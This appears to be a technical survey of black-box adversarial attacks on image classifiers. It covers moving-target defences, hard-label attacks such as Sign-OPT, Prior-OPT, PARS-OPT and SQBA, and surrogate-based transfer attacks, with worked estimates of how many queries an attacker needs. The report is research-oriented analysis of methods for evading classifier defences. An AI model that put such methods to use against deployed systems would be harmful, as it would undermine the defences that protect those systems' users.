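The calculation ignores the part of older gradients that lies at right angles to the present gradient. Including it would lower the cosine. For a full-size photograph the reduction is well under 1%, because the irrelevant random pattern is much larger, but in a search over only 972 smooth patterns it could be about a fifth. However, an attacker who could predict which way the gradient was turning could correct the old answers and exceed the ceiling.

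The ceiling matters most for adversarially trained networks. In the earlier flat-boundary calculation, an attacker needed about 280 labels for a standard ResNet-50 and 130,000 for an adversarially trained one. If both networks drifted at ρ = 0.999, the attacker could still succeed against the standard one, at least on a flat boundary, but never against the adversarially trained one, because no number of queries would help more than 500 queries to a fixed network.

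### Choosing a network at random

A moving-target defence changes the classifier while attackers are querying it. Several such defences for image classifiers choose at random from a fixed set, so they are examples of resampling.

*MULDEF* (2018) describes a defence that picks one of several networks (five in one test) at random each time it receives a picture. It also suggests returning the networks' majority label instead. This would give attackers a fixed target, the same average classifier they could find by repeatedly querying the random version.

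*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) gets more variety out of one network by dividing it into blocks. Each block has several parallel versions with different weights, and a switch sends the picture through a random version of each block. Three blocks with five versions each, for example, would give 125 possible paths. The attacker would face a much larger set of possible targets, but the set would stay the same throughout the attack.

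*EI-MTD* (2020) proposes switching randomly between networks on small local devices to stop attackers from getting consistent information by repeating queries. Individual answers become inconsistent, but the average answer stays the same if the odds of choosing each network do not change. *EI-MTD* also notes that switching achieves little if the same adversarial example fools all the networks, so the networks have to differ.

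### Replacing the networks every 1,000 queries

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) tested a defence that replaces its networks during use. The defence makes a pool of ten variants of one base network by adding random noise to its weights and retraining each variant on differently transformed pictures. Some variants also receive adversarial training. A detector sends suspicious-looking pictures to the adversarially trained variants and other pictures to the rest. The most confident network in the chosen group supplies the label. After 1,000 queries, a new pool replaces the old one.

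The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the network's loss on randomly altered pictures. The ranges for Morphence-2.0 cover two settings of the detector.

| Target | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, SPSA | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.7% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 39.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 97.2% | 59.4% | 75.4% | 59.1% |
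| Morphence-2.0 | 99.6% | 98.1–98.6% | 79.4–83.3% | 70.1–75.1% |

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the detector rather than the changing target. An earlier version of the defence replaced its pools in the same way but had no detector. Its best accuracy under SPSA was 62.8%, less than four percentage points above the adversarially trained network's. On MNIST, it already reached 97.8%.

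It is also unclear whether the target changed during any single search. Amich and colleagues used 5,000 test pictures and five pools that each lasted 1,000 queries, which suggests they counted each picture as one query and left out the many queries SPSA makes to alter it. If so, the attack faced only one pool while altering each picture. Within a pool, the choice of network depends only on the picture, so the same picture always gets the same label.

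In a separate experiment, Amich and colleagues tested whether finished adversarial examples still worked on later pools. They made the examples by querying only the first pool, then submitted them to the four later ones. About 87% of the MNIST examples that had fooled the first pool failed on the later pools, compared with about 21% on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 (the L∞ limit), or about 77 steps on the 255-step scale, which is very large for colour photographs. Smaller changes might not have lasted as well.

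For an attacker with a few thousand queries, replacing the pools resembles drift that happens in jumps. Over a longer period it is closer to resampling, because every pool is a random variation on the same base network. An old answer comes from a different variation, and a patient attacker could average over many pools. The program also needs time to train each new pool, which limits how often it can replace the old one.

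*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents a related design called fMTD. According to Amich and colleagues, fMTD also makes and retrains altered copies of a base network, but it replaces them when the system is idle and returns the majority label. The target is therefore fixed between replacements.

### Networks that keep changing

In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argues that a secure classifier will have to keep changing after its release, because attackers can exploit any fixed model, including a random one. In his simplest attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the network mislabels one, then submits that picture repeatedly. If the network mislabels 2% of pictures, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average to find one, so about 99.5% of the answers to 10,000 submissions will be wrong.

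Random answers make this attack harder but don't stop it. If the model mislabels even one picture more often than not, the attacker can repeat that picture and keep the error rate above 50%. Goodfellow's example of a model that changes with use is a classifier that memorises every picture it receives and refuses to label the same picture twice. An attacker could get around this by varying the picture slightly. Goodfellow presents the classifier only as an illustration, and his article reports no experiments.

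He also suggests limiting how many queries each user can make, since a model may lose accuracy on ordinary pictures if it changes too fast. The formula for the ceiling supports this, because the ceiling depends on how far the gradient turns between queries. If a network changes at a steady rate each day and its owner halves the daily number of queries, the effective number of queries falls by about half, however many days the attack lasts. With a human viewer, asking questions faster would help the attacker if drift depends on time, but not if it depends on how many pictures the viewer has seen.

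A useful classifier can drift only so far because, as Goodfellow points out, its decision boundary must stay fairly close to the true one or it will fail on ordinary pictures. Old and new gradients may therefore always point partly in the same direction. If their cosine never falls below 0.1, for instance, each very old answer is still worth a hundredth of a fresh one. The ceiling then disappears in principle, but the attacker would need about 50,000 old answers to match 500 fresh ones, which is far too many for a human viewer.

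Apparently no one has published a test of a label-only attack on a steadily drifting network, although the wider literature on networks that keep learning after release may contain one. The closest experiment, on Morphence-2.0, changed the target in jumps and used an attack with access to more than labels. The values of ρ in the table are illustrative, and the real value for a person could be higher or lower.

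### One change that fools every target

An attacker who can't tell which classifier will answer can look for a change that fools every possible target. In the example with five boundaries, a picture just beyond 0.30 fools three of the five networks. To fool all five, the attacker has to move a third farther from the panda photograph, beyond 0.40. An attacker who sees only labels also has to repeat the query to confirm that no network still answers "panda". If one of the five does, the chance of getting "gibbon" 14 times in a row is about 4%.

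The extra distance can be larger when the networks' gradients point in different directions. Suppose there are N networks with flat boundaries, each at the same distance D from the photograph, and that any two of their gradients have a cosine of c. The shortest change that reaches all N boundaries has a length of

D × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)c))

| Cosine between any two gradients | 5 networks | 100 networks |
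|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times D | 10 times D |
| 0.1 | 1.9 times D | 3.0 times D |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times D | 1.4 times D |

Adding networks to the set therefore forces the attacker to make a much larger change only if the networks have very little in common. Even with a cosine of 0.1, the length of the change stays below about 3.2 times D, however many networks there are.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, designed white-box attacks for a target that chooses among several known networks, which is a case of resampling. Their program first finds a change that does as much damage as possible to the whole group. It then gives more weight to the networks that resisted, finds another change, and repeats. The final attack chooses at random among these changes. This can work better than any single change, because for some pictures no change within the limit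 fools every network.

They tested the attacks on five standard ImageNet networks, including a ResNet-50, using an L2 limit of 0.8 and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. The last column below averages the results from whichever network best resisted the attack on each photograph.

| Attack | Average accuracy of the five networks | Accuracy of the most resistant network |
|---|---|---|
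| Best attack designed for one network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the networks' averaged outputs | 26.2% | 55% |
| One change aimed at all five | 16.2% | 36% |
| Random choice among several such changes | 15.1% | 24.2% |

An attack designed for a single network almost always fails to fool at least one of the others. But a single fixed change designed for all five fooled them all on 64% of the photographs. The change was limited to a length of 0.8, about four times the 0.209 that DeepFool needed for a single standard ResNet-50. The two studies used different photographs and networks, but on a typical photograph, fooling all five networks seems to require a change no more than about four times as long as fooling one. Spread over the whole picture, a change of 0.8 averages about half a step per pixel value, so it would be invisible.

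Perdomo and Singer also measured the extra length directly on five linear classifiers for MNIST digits, each trained with a different random three-quarters of the pixels set to zero. To do as much damage as the random choice among changes, the best single change had to be about 20% longer, and an attack on the averaged classifier had to be 60% longer. Averaging is therefore an inefficient way to find a change that fools every classifier in a set, but a label-only attacker does roughly this when pooling labels from different networks.

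These white-box attackers knew every network in the set. An attacker with only 1,000 labels would start with a much worse direction, and lengthening the perturbation would be harder to hide because the change is already visible.

Under drift, the family also includes future versions of the target. If the boundary stays at the same distance but keeps turning, a change made to the input now must be 1/ρᵐ times as long to work m queries later. At ρ = 0.999, this is about 10% longer after 100 queries, twice as long after 693, and 2.7 times as long after 1,000. An adversarial example that only just works on a drifting target is therefore likely to fail soon, even if the attacker found the right direction.

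## Replacing queries with a surrogate model

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute its gradient any number of times without querying the target. If the two networks make similar mistakes, the surrogate's gradient points partly in the same direction as the target's, so the attacker can start with that direction instead of a random one. Noise and drift in the target's answers do not affect the surrogate's gradient. But the surrogate may be a poor match for the target, and the attacker can find that out only by querying the target.

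### What a surrogate's gradient is worth in labels

Researchers call a direction taken from a surrogate a prior, because the attacker has it before querying the target. Its usefulness depends on the cosine between it and the target's gradient. In the flat-boundary calculation for a full-size photograph, a direction estimated from 1,000 noiseless labels has a cosine of 0.065. The same formula gives the number of labels needed to match a prior with a given cosine.

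| Cosine between the prior and the target's gradient | Noiseless labels needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 24 |
| 0.03 | about 210 |
| 0.065 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,400 |
| 0.2 | about 9,900 |

A surrogate can therefore save many queries even if it is a bad copy of the target. A prior with a cosine of 0.1 is 84 degrees from the true gradient, but it is as useful as more than 2,000 labels, over twice the attacker's whole budget of 1,000.

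In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this cosine in their theory but do not measure it between real networks, because their attack works without it. The success rates of transfer attacks give a rough idea of its size.

### The distance along a ray

Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, searches for the best direction in which to change the photograph. A ray that starts at the panda photograph and runs in a direction θ may at some point reach images with a different label. The attack minimises the distance at which this first happens:

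g(θ) = the smallest λ at which (photograph + λθ) gets a wrong label, where θ has length 1

The function g(θ) is the distance to the decision boundary along the direction θ. Unlike the label, which changes abruptly, g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so it has a gradient that the attacker can try to estimate.

Measuring g takes a binary search of tens of queries. Sign-OPT, the older attack that Prior-OPT extends, mostly avoids these searches. It turns the ray slightly in a random direction, goes out to the old boundary distance, and queries the image there. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer along the new ray, and if it is still "panda", the boundary is farther away. One query therefore shows whether the turn helped, but not by how much.

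Ma and colleagues use 200 directions for each gradient estimate. On a full-size photograph, an estimate from 200 random directions has an expected cosine similarity of only 0.029 with the true gradient, and a budget of 1,000 queries allows just a few estimates.

### Getting a gradient from the surrogate

The ideal prior would be the gradient of g on the surrogate. The attacker can measure g there by binary search without querying the target, but the search returns only a distance, not a gradient. Prior-OPT gets around this with a second function, h, the surrogate's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. This difference is zero on the surrogate's decision boundary.

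The program first finds the distance λ₀ at which the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary. It then keeps λ₀ fixed and computes how h changes as the ray turns. Suppose a small turn makes h positive, so that the surrogate again labels the image at that distance "panda". The boundary must now be farther out, which means that g has risen too. How much farther depends on how steeply h falls along the ray, and this slope is the same whichever way the ray turns. The two gradients therefore differ only by a constant factor:

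∇g = −∇h / (∂h/∂λ)

Since h falls as the ray crosses the boundary, ∂h/∂λ is negative and the factor is positive. The attacker needs only the direction of the gradient, so ∇h is enough. The result holds as long as the surrogate's scores change smoothly and ∂h/∂λ is not zero at the boundary.

Where the program computes the gradient matters a good deal. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) moved original photographs towards adversarial examples and recomputed the network's gradient along the way. The cosine between the gradient and the direction of travel was almost 1 near the original photograph, but nearly 0 about a fifth of the way along. A gradient computed at the photograph is therefore a poor guide to the boundary, even on the same network. Prior-OPT computes a new gradient on the surrogate's boundary in every round.

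When an attacker needs a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon", a ray that reaches that label on the target may never reach it on the surrogate. Prior-OPT then uses another wrong label that the surrogate gives along the ray, which probably makes the prior less accurate.

### Weighting a poor prior

The program now has one or more priors and a set of random directions. The best estimate it can build from them is the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span, which is the part of the gradient that some combination of them can reproduce. To calculate it, the program first makes all the directions perpendicular to each other, starting with the priors. As a result, two surrogates with nearly identical gradients contribute little more than one would. The program then multiplies each direction by the gradient's component along it and adds the results.

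Measuring the components takes the most queries. A simpler version of the attack, Prior-Sign-OPT, spends one query on each direction and uses only the sign of the answer, so a prior gets no more weight than any of the random directions. With 200 directions in total, adding a prior with a cosine of 0.1 raises the expected cosine only from 0.029 to 0.036. Even a perfect prior would give just 0.07, because it would have the same weight as each of the 199 random directions.

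Prior-OPT measures the priors more carefully:

1. It queries the target once for each random direction and combines the signed directions into one average direction.
2. It turns the ray slightly towards each prior, and then towards the average direction, and measures each new boundary distance by binary search.
3. It weights each direction by the change in distance.

In symbols, the weight of a prior p is

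weight = (g(θ + σp) − g(θ)) / σ

where σ is the size of the turn. If turning towards a prior hardly changes the distance, the prior gets almost no weight. If the turn lengthens the distance, the attacker can go the opposite way, so a prior that is consistently wrong is also useful.

With one prior, the cosine of the combined estimate is about

√(α² + c²(1 − α²))

where α is the prior's cosine with the true gradient and c is the cosine that the random directions achieve by themselves. If α is 0.1 and c is 0.029, the result is 0.104, almost three times what Prior-Sign-OPT gets from the same prior. If α is 0, the result is simply c.

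Ma and colleagues calculate that a single prior improves the estimate if α² is greater than about 2/(πd), where d is the number of dimensions. For a full-size photograph, α has to exceed only 0.002, which is less than the typical cosine of a random direction. However, this calculation compares equal numbers of directions and leaves out the binary searches. If the two searches take 20 queries each, α has to exceed about 0.013, which is still low, for the prior to help more than spending those 40 queries on more random directions.

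Random directions help the search keep improving when the surrogate is a poor match for the target model. Ma and colleagues tested this by trying to make GC ViT, a vision transformer, give photographs a chosen wrong label. Using only priors from a ResNet-50, the attack stopped improving after about 5,000 queries and succeeded on 2.3% of photographs. Sign-OPT, which uses random directions and no surrogate, reached 61.2% after 20,000 queries, and Prior-OPT, which uses both, reached 60.5%. In this test, adding the prior to random directions made little difference to the final success rate.

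### Distances with and without priors

The table gives mean L2 distances from Ma and colleagues' attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which any wrong label counted as a success. The rows without a surrogate are for Sign-OPT, and the others are for Prior-OPT. ViT, Swin and ConViT are vision transformers.

| Target | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 37.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
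| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Five networks | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| ViT | None | 51.1 | 25.3 | 4.6 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| ViT | ConViT | 26.6 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| Swin | None | 86.4 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| Swin | ResNet-50 | 69.4 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Swin | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 41.2 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| Swin | Five networks | 37.7 | 12.1 | 2.6 |

A ResNet-50 is a good surrogate for ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, and halves the distance at 1,000 queries. On ViT it shortens the distance by only a sixth, and by 10,000 queries the attack does slightly worse than without a surrogate. ConViT, whose design is closer to ViT's, helps throughout. A badly matched surrogate probably helps early on, when almost any hint is better than a random direction, but later uses more queries in binary searches than it saves.

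Priors can do more harm in the L∞ norm. On ViT, after 10,000 queries, the mean L∞ distance was 0.064 without a surrogate, 0.123 with a ResNet-50, and 0.106 with both a ResNet-50 and ConViT. The theory behind the weighting is about the gradient of the L2 distance, which may be why the benefit does not carry over to L∞.

At 1,000 queries, even the smallest distance in the table, 15.6, is an average change of about 10/255 per pixel value. With so few queries, the surrogate is more useful for choosing the starting direction. In this version of Prior-OPT, that direction is the pattern produced by a white-box attack on the surrogate. The table compares success rates at an L2 limit of 12.3, or about 8/255 per pixel value on average.

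| Target | Surrogate | Random start, 1,000 queries | Start from the surrogate, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 94.6% |
| SENet-154 | ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 72.5% |
| ViT | ConViT | 26.2% | 83.6% |
| GC ViT | ConViT | 10.0% | 63.2% |

Both columns report searches that use priors, so the difference comes from the starting direction alone. On ResNet-101, this attack used one well-matched surrogate and reached a mean distance of 4.9 with 1,000 queries, while Sign-OPT needed 10,000 to reach 4.8.

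The surrogate helps less when the attacker needs the model to give a particular label. Prior-OPT then cannot start from a white-box attack on the surrogate, and the benefit of its priors varies with the target model. On Inception-v4, the mean distance from the original image after 2,000 queries was 65.2 without a surrogate, 49.8 with one and 42.6 with two. On ViT, it was 41.9 without a surrogate and 40.0 with two. Changes this large are easy to see, so getting a panda labelled as a gibbon remains difficult with 2,000 queries.

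Prior-OPT also takes more computing time. A 10,000-query attack on ResNet-101 took 342 seconds per photograph, compared with 112 for Sign-OPT. The extra time would matter little to an attacker who has to pay for queries or wait for a person to answer them.

### Adding momentum

Prior-OPT improves the gradient estimate but still updates the ray in the ordinary way, by turning it against the latest gradient. PARS-OPT, the attack that Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, also keeps a momentum direction that accumulates earlier steps. In each round it mixes the current ray with the momentum direction, estimates the gradient at this "lookahead" position, and uses the estimate to update both the ray and the momentum direction.

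The program updates the ray with the projection that Prior-OPT would use. For the momentum, it enlarges the part of the projection that comes from random directions, because a few random directions capture very little of a gradient with 150,528 components. With 200 random directions and no priors, the projection recovers on average about 1/1,200 of the gradient, so the program multiplies it by about 1,200. Each enlarged estimate is very noisy but correct on average, and the errors partly cancel as the momentum accumulates.

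Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the search, the gap to the shortest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). For a real network, g can have many local low points, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof of how well the attack works.

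The table gives mean L2 distances on Swin for any wrong label. ARS-OPT is the same accelerated search without a surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| ARS-OPT in 9,408 dimensions | None | 23.0 | 4.0 |

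Acceleration and priors each help, and they help more together. But the last row shows that a poorly matched surrogate can help less than a good choice of search space. When Xu and colleagues drew the random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of 150,528, the attack did better without a surrogate than PARS-OPT did with a ResNet-50. Adding the ResNet-50 to this smaller search made the result at 10,000 queries slightly worse, at 4.3.

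PARS-OPT also worked on a CLIP model. With 10,000 queries and an L2 limit of 12.3, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of photographs. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% and PARS-OPT on 65.8%. A surrogate can therefore be useful even when it was trained quite differently from the target, since CLIP learned from captioned pictures and the ResNet-50 from ImageNet's labels. Ma and colleagues had raised Prior-OPT's success rate on the same kind of target to 89.8% by using five surrogates.

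### Attacks with 100 to 1,000 queries

Park and colleagues designed the Small-Query Black-Box Attack, or SQBA, to work with even fewer queries. It starts with the sign of the surrogate's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value, and uses a binary search to find the target's boundary. In each later round, it computes surrogate gradients at several points between the original photograph and the surrogate's adversarial example. It tries these gradients on the target and keeps the one that brings the altered image closest to the photograph while the label stays wrong.

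When the surrogate's gradients no longer produce useful steps, SQBA switches to random changes like those in HopSkipJump. It relies on the surrogate either fully or not at all, which is cruder than Prior-OPT's weighting but saves the queries needed to measure the weights.

The table compares SQBA with HopSkipJump on two standard networks, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. An attack succeeds if the L2 length of the change is at most a tenth of the photograph's. For a full-size photograph of medium brightness, that limit is about 20.

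| Target | Attack | 100 queries | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| VGG-16 | SQBA | 65.5% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | SQBA | 33.8% | 38.2% | 55.2% |

On both networks, most of SQBA's successes come within the first 100 queries, so the surrogate helps mainly by providing a good starting pattern. DPAttack, which uses no surrogate, achieved a similar 66% with 100 queries on a standard ResNet-50, at an L∞ limit that allows about the same L2 length. The targets and limits differ, and VGG networks are often easier to fool, but the similarity suggests that an attack can also find a good starting pattern with few queries and no surrogate.

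The advantage nearly disappears on adversarially trained targets. Park and colleagues attacked standard and adversarially trained versions of two networks on CIFAR-10, using standard surrogates throughout. These are the success rates at 1,000 queries:

| Target | HopSkipJump | SQBA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| MobileNet-V2, standard | 85.6% | 95.6% |
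| MobileNet-V2, adversarially trained | 27.6% | 31.9% |

With 1,000 test images per target, the difference on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 is far too small to be meaningful, and chance could explain part of the difference on MobileNet-V2. Park and colleagues tested these targets only at 750 and 1,000 queries. The surrogate might still have given SQBA a lead at 100 queries, where SQBA's advantage on standard networks was largest.

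### Transfer attacks without queries

In a pure transfer attack, a pattern that fits the surrogate too closely often fails on the target. Attackers try to avoid this by averaging the gradient over several steps, computing it on shifted or resized copies of the picture, or mixing in parts of other pictures. LGV, one of the strongest methods, attacks many slightly different versions of the same surrogate so that the pattern depends less on any one set of weights.

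Djilani and colleagues tested the LGV attack at RobustBlack's usual L∞ limit of 4/255. It succeeded 87.39% of the time against a standard target and 2.17% of the time against one that had undergone a form of adversarial training from 2020. The success rate of AutoAttack, which has access to the target's own gradient, fell much less.

The flat-boundary calculation shows why the difference is so large. At this limit, an attack on a typical photograph needs a cosine of only 0.034 against a standard ResNet-50 but 0.59 against an adversarially trained one. Two networks can easily be similar enough to reach 0.034 while falling far short of 0.59.

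The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how well gradients match between networks. Since LGV fools the standard target on most photographs, its patterns must usually have a cosine of at least about 0.034 with the best direction, about half of the 0.065 obtainable from 1,000 noiseless labels. The true cosine could be considerably higher, because the calculation gives only a minimum and the boundaries of standard networks are curved. For adversarially trained targets, the low success rate shows only that the cosine is usually below about 0.59.

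### Combining surrogates with feedback

BASES, another attack in RobustBlack, makes its patterns on a group of surrogates and uses queries to set each surrogate's weight. The attacker chooses a set of weights, makes a pattern that fools the weighted group, and submits the altered photograph to the target. The target's response shows whether the new weights are better. With ten surrogates, the attacker adjusts only ten weights instead of 150,528 pixel values, so the search can be very short. TREMBA, a related method, trains a network on the surrogates to turn a short list of numbers into a pattern, then searches for the best list.

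BASES normally compares the target's scores to check whether new weights have brought the panda closer to the boundary. With only labels, the attacker could do little more than try different weights until some worked. BASES therefore probably succeeds more often than a label-only version would with the same number of queries.

At 4/255, BASES succeeded on 81.08% of photographs against a standard ResNet-50 but only 2.83% against an adversarially trained one. Feedback did not prevent this drop because every surrogate in the group was a standard network. Changing the weights given to the surrogates can only combine their directions, and no combination pointed closely enough towards the adversarially trained target's boundary.

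The results change when the surrogates are themselves robust networks:

| Target | Standard surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Robust surrogates make BASES ten times as successful against Swin-L, raising its success rate to 12.55%. That is almost half of AutoAttack's rate on the same network and several times the 1.65% that SignFlip achieved with 1,000 labels. Across all the attacks and robust targets, Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

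### Why the surrogate must resemble the target

BASES drops from 81.08% to 17.94% against a standard target when its surrogates are robust, so robust surrogates are not always better. According to one theory of transfer, a pattern works on another network if the two networks' gradients are similar and the surrogate's loss changes smoothly. Adversarially trained networks have flatter decision boundaries, so if smoothness were the main factor, their patterns should transfer well to both standard and robust targets. The drop suggests that gradient similarity matters more.

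This is probably because the two kinds of network respond to different changes in a picture. Adversarial training makes a network insensitive to many of the fine-grained patterns that work best against a standard one, so a change made on a standard surrogate consists mostly of details that hardly affect a robust target. When the surrogate is robust, the attacker finds broader changes that could alter the surrogate's own label. A standard network may be less sensitive to these than to fine-grained patterns, and at 4/255 they are often too small to fool it.

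Network design also matters, as the results for ViT and ConViT show, but it cannot make up for a mismatch in training. Park and colleagues' standard surrogates were of little use against adversarially trained targets with only 3,072 input values, where a search needs far fewer labels. Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates against adversarially trained targets and found that Prior-OPT with two such surrogates outperformed the other attacks they tried. Xu and colleagues got a similar result for PARS-OPT with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both groups plot these results without listing the values. Some of the surrogates also had the same ResNet-50 design as their targets, so the tests may overstate how well the attacks work when the attacker has to guess the target's design.

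An attacker who does not know how the owner trained the target could use a few queries to find out. Patterns from standard surrogates fool most standard networks and almost no robust ones, so trying them on five or six photographs would usually show which kind the target is. The attacker could then switch to robust surrogates if necessary. Many are available, because researchers publish their best robust networks for others to test. Djilani and colleagues checked the top 20 defences on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet and found that none of the designers had examined whether their defence might also help attackers by serving as a surrogate.

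## All the limits at once

A surrogate is more useful the less the attacker can learn from the target's own answers. Each of the earlier formulas describes one limit on those answers. Combining them gives an estimate for the illustrative viewer, who answers 1,000 questions, makes random mistakes 10% of the time, is unsure near the boundary and changes slowly. The figures are this report's own estimates, not published measurements.

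### What 1,000 answers are worth

The calculation assumes a flat boundary, an image that already lies on it, and an attacker who uses every label for one gradient estimate. It sets the blur at s × r = 0.1 and the drift at ρ = 0.999 per query.

| Limits on the attacker | Noiseless labels of equal value | Gradient cosine | Boundary distance, compared with the shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels | 1,000 | 0.065 | 15 times |
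| The same, with 10% flips | 640 | 0.052 | 19 times |
| The same, with flips and blur | 40 | 0.013 | 77 times |
| The same, with flips, blur and drift | 17 | 0.0086 | 117 times |

Without noise, each label adds an average of 0.80 along the gradient. This average is the constant α in the cosine formula. Flips reduce it to 0.64, and flips and blur together reduce it to 0.16. With drift, 1,000 answers are only as useful as 433 fresh ones, even with the best weighting. Putting 433 and 0.16 into the formula gives a cosine of 0.0086. These calculations treat the blurred boundary as a straight slope, as PopSkipJump does. The full S-shaped curve would lower the last two cosines by about 4%.

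A random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.002, so the attacker's estimate is about four times as good as a guess. The estimate varies a lot by chance, however, and in about two-thirds of attacks its cosine would fall between 0.006 and 0.011.

Of the three flaws in the answers, blur does the most damage. It divides the cosine by four, while drift reduces it by about a third and label flips by about a fifth. Having few labels reduces the cosine even more than blur does, since a white-box attacker has a cosine of 1 and 1,000 perfect labels give only 0.065. Asking more questions would barely help this attacker, because with drift even unlimited labels would raise the cosine only from 0.0086 to 0.0092. If there were no drift, 25,000 noisy labels would bring it back to 0.065.

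The calculation leaves out drift that moves the boundary toward or away from the photograph. Blur makes this drift less harmful. An attacker who misses a sharp boundary by 2r needs about 55 times as many labels. At s × r = 0.1, the same error requires only about 1.4 times as many, because the probability of "gibbon" still changes at almost the same rate at that distance from the boundary.

DeepFool's distances for the two ResNet-50 networks let us estimate how far an attacker would have to move in such a poor direction. With 1,000 perfect labels, the attacker would reach the standard network's boundary at an L2 distance of about 3 and the adversarially trained network's at about 56. With all the limits, those distances would rise to about 24 and 420. A distance of 24 is an average change of 16/255 per pixel value, while 420 is farther than an all-black picture is from an all-white one. These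 estimates are still optimistic for the attacker, because real boundaries curve and finding a noisy boundary also takes queries.

### Searching a smaller space

If an attacker searches 1,000 dimensions instead of 150,528, the same flawed answers give a cosine of about 0.10 times the share of the gradient's length that lies in the smaller space. For a randomly chosen space, that share is only 0.08, so the cosine is still the original 0.0086.

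Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, found that a much better choice of space, with a sixteenth of the dimensions (9,408), could hold half of the gradient's length. They say this raises the expected cosine from about 0.02 to 0.06 with 100 noiseless labels. Their own formula gives about 0.04, because the attacker estimates the recoverable part four times as well but loses half of the gradient.

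A good search space also reduces the effect of blur, because each random change moves the image farther along the gradient. The table shows both effects for an attacker under all the limits. The share for 1,000 dimensions, a tenth of the gradient's squared length, is an assumption.

| Dimensions searched | Share of the gradient's length | Cosine if s × r stays at 0.1 | Cosine with random changes of the same length as before |
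|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 9,408 | 0.5 | 0.017 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.033 | about 0.09 |

In the last row, the attacker does better with noisy answers from a drifting target than the full search does with 1,000 perfect ones. The result depends on finding a small space that suits the target. If the target is a network, the attacker can use low frequencies or find a space by studying other networks. One method Li and colleagues tested computes gradients for many pictures on a reference network and keeps the directions in which the gradients vary most. It isn't known which small space would hold a large share of a person's gradient.

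### Starting from a surrogate

Noise and drift don't change a surrogate's gradient, so the gradient's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the target's. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports the average cosine similarity between the gradients of surrogate and target networks. At the original photograph, it was 0.016 in one comparison and 0.0021 in another. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over 20 points near its decision boundary raised these figures to 0.023 and 0.0030.

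A surrogate with a cosine of 0.023 is far less useful than 1,000 perfect labels, but its cosine is nearly three times the 0.0086 that flawed labels give under all the limits. Combining the surrogate with perfect labels, using the best weights, gives 0.069, so the surrogate adds little. Combining it with the flawed labels gives 0.025, most of which comes from the surrogate. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.003 would be worse than even the flawed labels.

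Several surrogates can do better than one. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) searched only among the gradients of a few reference networks. On Inception-v3, it needed a median of 96 queries, compared with 222 for an earlier attack, and its failure rate was 1.1% rather than 4.2%. The attack compares the target's scores, but the idea also suits an attacker with few labels. Suppose that ten surrogates have gradients at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.02 with the target's gradient. The best combination of them has a cosine of 0.063. Because the attacker has only ten weights to find, the 1,000 flawed labels are enough to get close to the best combination, with a cosine of about 0.06. A plain average of the ten gradients would do as well if they were equally good, so the labels are useful mainly when some surrogates are misleading.

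The attacker can also use the labels to test finished pictures instead of estimating a gradient. If a picture lies well beyond the blurred region and each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. A budget of 1,000 answers is then enough to test 200 pictures made on surrogates, although the attacker would have to check any success again. This approach can still fail if the target drifts away from the surrogates.

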